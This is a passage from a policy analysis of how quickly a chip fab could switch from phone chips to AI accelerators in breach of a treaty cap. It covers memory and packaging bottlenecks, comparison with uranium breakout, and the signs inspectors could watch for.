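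A cap would probably allow some accelerator production, so manufacturers would legally have finished designs, tested masks and experienced staff. Negotiators should therefore plan for the fastest switch, at least in fabs that already make accelerators. A fab run by another company couldn't simply use the same masks. NVIDIA's designs for TSMC, for instance, would have to be redesigned for SMIC's process.

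### A move to another process

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers need two or three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced technology. Raising production takes another one or two years. A company that starts with an unfamiliar process could therefore need three to five years.

The wait is shorter if the accelerator design already exists and only the fab has to change. Wei told investors in 2025 that TSMC's 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm processes have about 85 to 90 percent of their tools in common. Wei said this overlap made conversion much easier, though "not free". TSMC was already using 7 nm capacity to support 5 nm production and converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm.

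TSMC was still converting 5 nm tools a year later, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It hasn't said how long it takes to convert a given amount of capacity. To move the example's 10,000 wafers a month to 3 nm, it would have to install the missing tools and check that the whole process worked. That would probably take many months, and the first wafers would then take the usual 14 to 20 weeks to make.

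Conversion is still likely to be faster than building a fab, which takes 18 to 24 months on average according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). A new production line earns little at first. TSMC (2024) expected to start 2 nm production in the last quarter of 2025 and to see meaningful revenue from it around the end of the following quarter. Production started on time, and 2 nm chips brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

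The table combines these figures, using the estimate of one to two months for masks.

| What the government already has | First finished chips | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Design and masks for the fab's process | 4 to 6 months | Soon afterwards |
| Design for the fab's process, but no masks | 5 to 8 months | About a year |
| No design, but experience with the process | 1.5 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years |
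| No design and an unfamiliar process | 2.5 to 4 years | 3 to 5 years |

### How memory and packaging limit the switch

Each H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so making 441,000 H200s a month would require 2.6 million stacks a month. A wafer has room for about 520 memory dies of the type the H200 uses, and each stack contains eight, so one wafer supplies at most 65 stacks. Even if every die worked, the fab would need about 40,000 memory wafers a month. That is about 40 percent of the HBM capacity Micron plans to have by the end of 2026.

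The chips would also need interposers of roughly 1,600 square millimetres each. About 27 fit on a wafer, so packaging would take some 16,000 interposer wafers a month, or 12 to 18 percent of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

A government could take memory and packaging from accelerators that the cap allowed, but that would mostly replace one accelerator with another. To raise the total, it would need extra supplies. Suppose it found 10,000 more memory wafers and 5,000 more interposer wafers a month:

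| Input | Wafers a month | H200s they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 | 441,000 |
| HBM | 10,000 | 108,000 |
| Interposers | 5,000 | 135,000 |

HBM is the tightest limit, so the government could make only 108,000 accelerators a month, about a quarter of what the logic wafers allow. It would need to switch only about 2,450 logic wafers to accelerators and could still make phone chips on the other 7,550.

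This would still be a large breach of the cap. In about 54 days, one month's output of chips, running at half their peak speed, could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. A design with graphics memory, like NVIDIA's Rubin CPX, could avoid the limits on both HBM and interposers.

### Memory makers have already switched lines

To make more HBM for accelerators, a memory company has to take wafers from its ordinary products and have enough stacking equipment. IFP notes that SK hynix depends on one supplier, Hanmi, for nearly all its bonding machines, and that these machines limit its HBM output at least as much as wafers do.

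Even so, HBM takes up about a fifth of the three big makers' memory wafers, which leaves fewer for ordinary memory. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two thirds of customers' demand for memory. American PC companies were looking to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT for ordinary memory, and NVIDIA was expected to cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips.

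Memory prices then rose. In January, Wei expected phone and PC sales to grow very little because memory was becoming more expensive. By July, TSMC reported that rising component prices were hurting consumer products. Moving production lines to HBM caused only part of the increase, since AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory.

Packaging plants can switch too. Huang announced in early 2025 that NVIDIA would move capacity from the type of interposer used for the H200 to the type used for Blackwell. IFP points out that the two packaging types share some equipment, but their interposers need different materials and processes.

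### 100,000 H200s or 75,000 B200s

IFP has estimated what H200 production for China could cost American customers. The H200 and NVIDIA's newer B200 can use identical HBM3E stacks, six for an H200 and eight for a B200. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore supply

100,000 × 6 / 8 = 75,000 B200s.

The estimate assumes that memory makers can't produce any more HBM3E however much customers offer to pay, so IFP treats 75,000 as a maximum. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200 with 8-bit numbers, so the lost B200s would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s that replaced them.

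This is good evidence that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can be redirected from one accelerator to another. It doesn't show that a fab can switch from phone chips to accelerators, since phones don't use HBM. The tools that phone chips and accelerators share in logic fabs are better evidence for that switch.

TSMC's revenue also supports this, though less directly. In the last quarter of 2025, phones provided 32 percent of its revenue and high-performance computing 55 percent, according to TSMC. Two quarters later, phones provided 22 percent and computing 66 percent. Phone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion to $8.8 billion, while computing revenue rose from $18.5 billion to $26.5 billion. Some of the change is seasonal, since phone makers tend to order more chips late in the year. TSMC also expanded its capacity.

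US export rules also treat production of different chips as interchangeable. The January 2026 rule requires an exporter to certify that chips for China won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make "similar node or more advanced integrated circuits" for American users, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. This condition depends on the process node, not the product. IFP reads it as covering phone processors, gaming cards and server processors as well as accelerators. On that reading, an exporter would break the condition if an H200 for China used a wafer that would otherwise have made phone processors for American users. The rule is better evidence of how officials see the industry than of how quickly a fab can change products.

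Two months later, in early March, NVIDIA reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Chinese approval, and gave the capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips. Later that month, Huang said H200 production would resume. The two accelerators use different process nodes, so NVIDIA was probably changing its bookings for future production rather than converting a production line within weeks.

### Phone chips compared with a stock of reactor fuel

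In the earlier example, starting with reactor fuel instead of natural uranium cuts an enrichment plant's breakout time from a year to about 16 weeks, because most of the separative work is already done. A stock of phone chips doesn't shorten the time needed to make accelerators, because finished phone chips can't be turned into them. The government can reassign only the production line that made the chips, and the new wafers have to go through every step from the beginning.

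A stock of accelerator dies and HBM stacks, however, would save time, because a government would only need to package and test them, which takes 4 to 8 weeks. Huawei's supply of dies from TSMC shows that a company can build up a stock like this. In the example, if the fab switched all 10,000 wafers, limited memory would leave it with 333,000 unused dies a month, which the government could keep until it found more HBM. A treaty would therefore need to limit stocks of dies and memory as well as finished accelerators.

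If only firmware keeps an accelerator below the legal limit, its maker could upgrade it even faster, because it wouldn't need the fab. Such accelerators resemble a stock of enriched uranium more than phone chips do.

Uranium breakout also has a clearer end point, when a state has enough material for a bomb. By then, other governments have lost much of their chance to stop it. Producing the first accelerators over a cap would be far less decisive, because the government would still need months to install them and train a model. Other countries could respond during that time, for instance by withholding spare parts for the fab's machines.

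### What inspectors would see

Judging by the industry's usual production times, inspectors who saw a fab start its first accelerator wafers would have 18 to 28 weeks of warning before finished chips appeared, while those who saw only the packaging plant would have 4 to 8 weeks.

| Time | Sign of a switch |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months before production | Larger orders for HBM or packaging equipment |
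| 1 to 2 months before | New masks with one very large die in each exposure area |
| First day | Production records that assign wafers to an accelerator's masks |
| First few weeks | Outlines of large dies on unfinished wafers |
| 14 to 20 weeks after | Fewer phone chips and more large dies leaving the fab |
| 18 to 28 weeks after | Finished accelerators |

The earliest signs of a switch are ambiguous. Memory makers negotiate with customers roughly 6 to 12 months ahead, but a company that legally makes some accelerators has good reasons to order HBM. Contracts with the fab might not be a clear sign either, because IFP notes that customers reserve capacity years in advance and choose the product much later.

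Masks show the product more clearly, since a mask for a phone chip usually has several copies of a small die. But a single fab runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year, according to SemiAnalysis, so inspectors would have many masks to check. A fab that already had the accelerator's masks wouldn't need to order new ones.

Production records would give the best warning if inspectors could see them at any time and compare them with the wafers. If a government expelled the inspectors first, that would also be a warning, as it is at an enrichment plant.

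Phone companies would notice the loss of 6.4 million chips a month, but only after the fab had finished the wafers already in production. If the fab switched only the 2,450 wafers that the memory supply allowed, phone companies would lose about 1.6 million chips, which the fab could blame on ordinary shortages.

Smaller diversions would be harder to see. Fabs usually move wafers in carriers of up to 25, and one carrier could yield about 1,100 accelerator dies. Even a single wafer could yield 44, nearly three times the number of H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored in one place. Inspectors would miss diversions of this size if they watched only for a drop in phone chip production, so they would still have to count individual wafers and dies.
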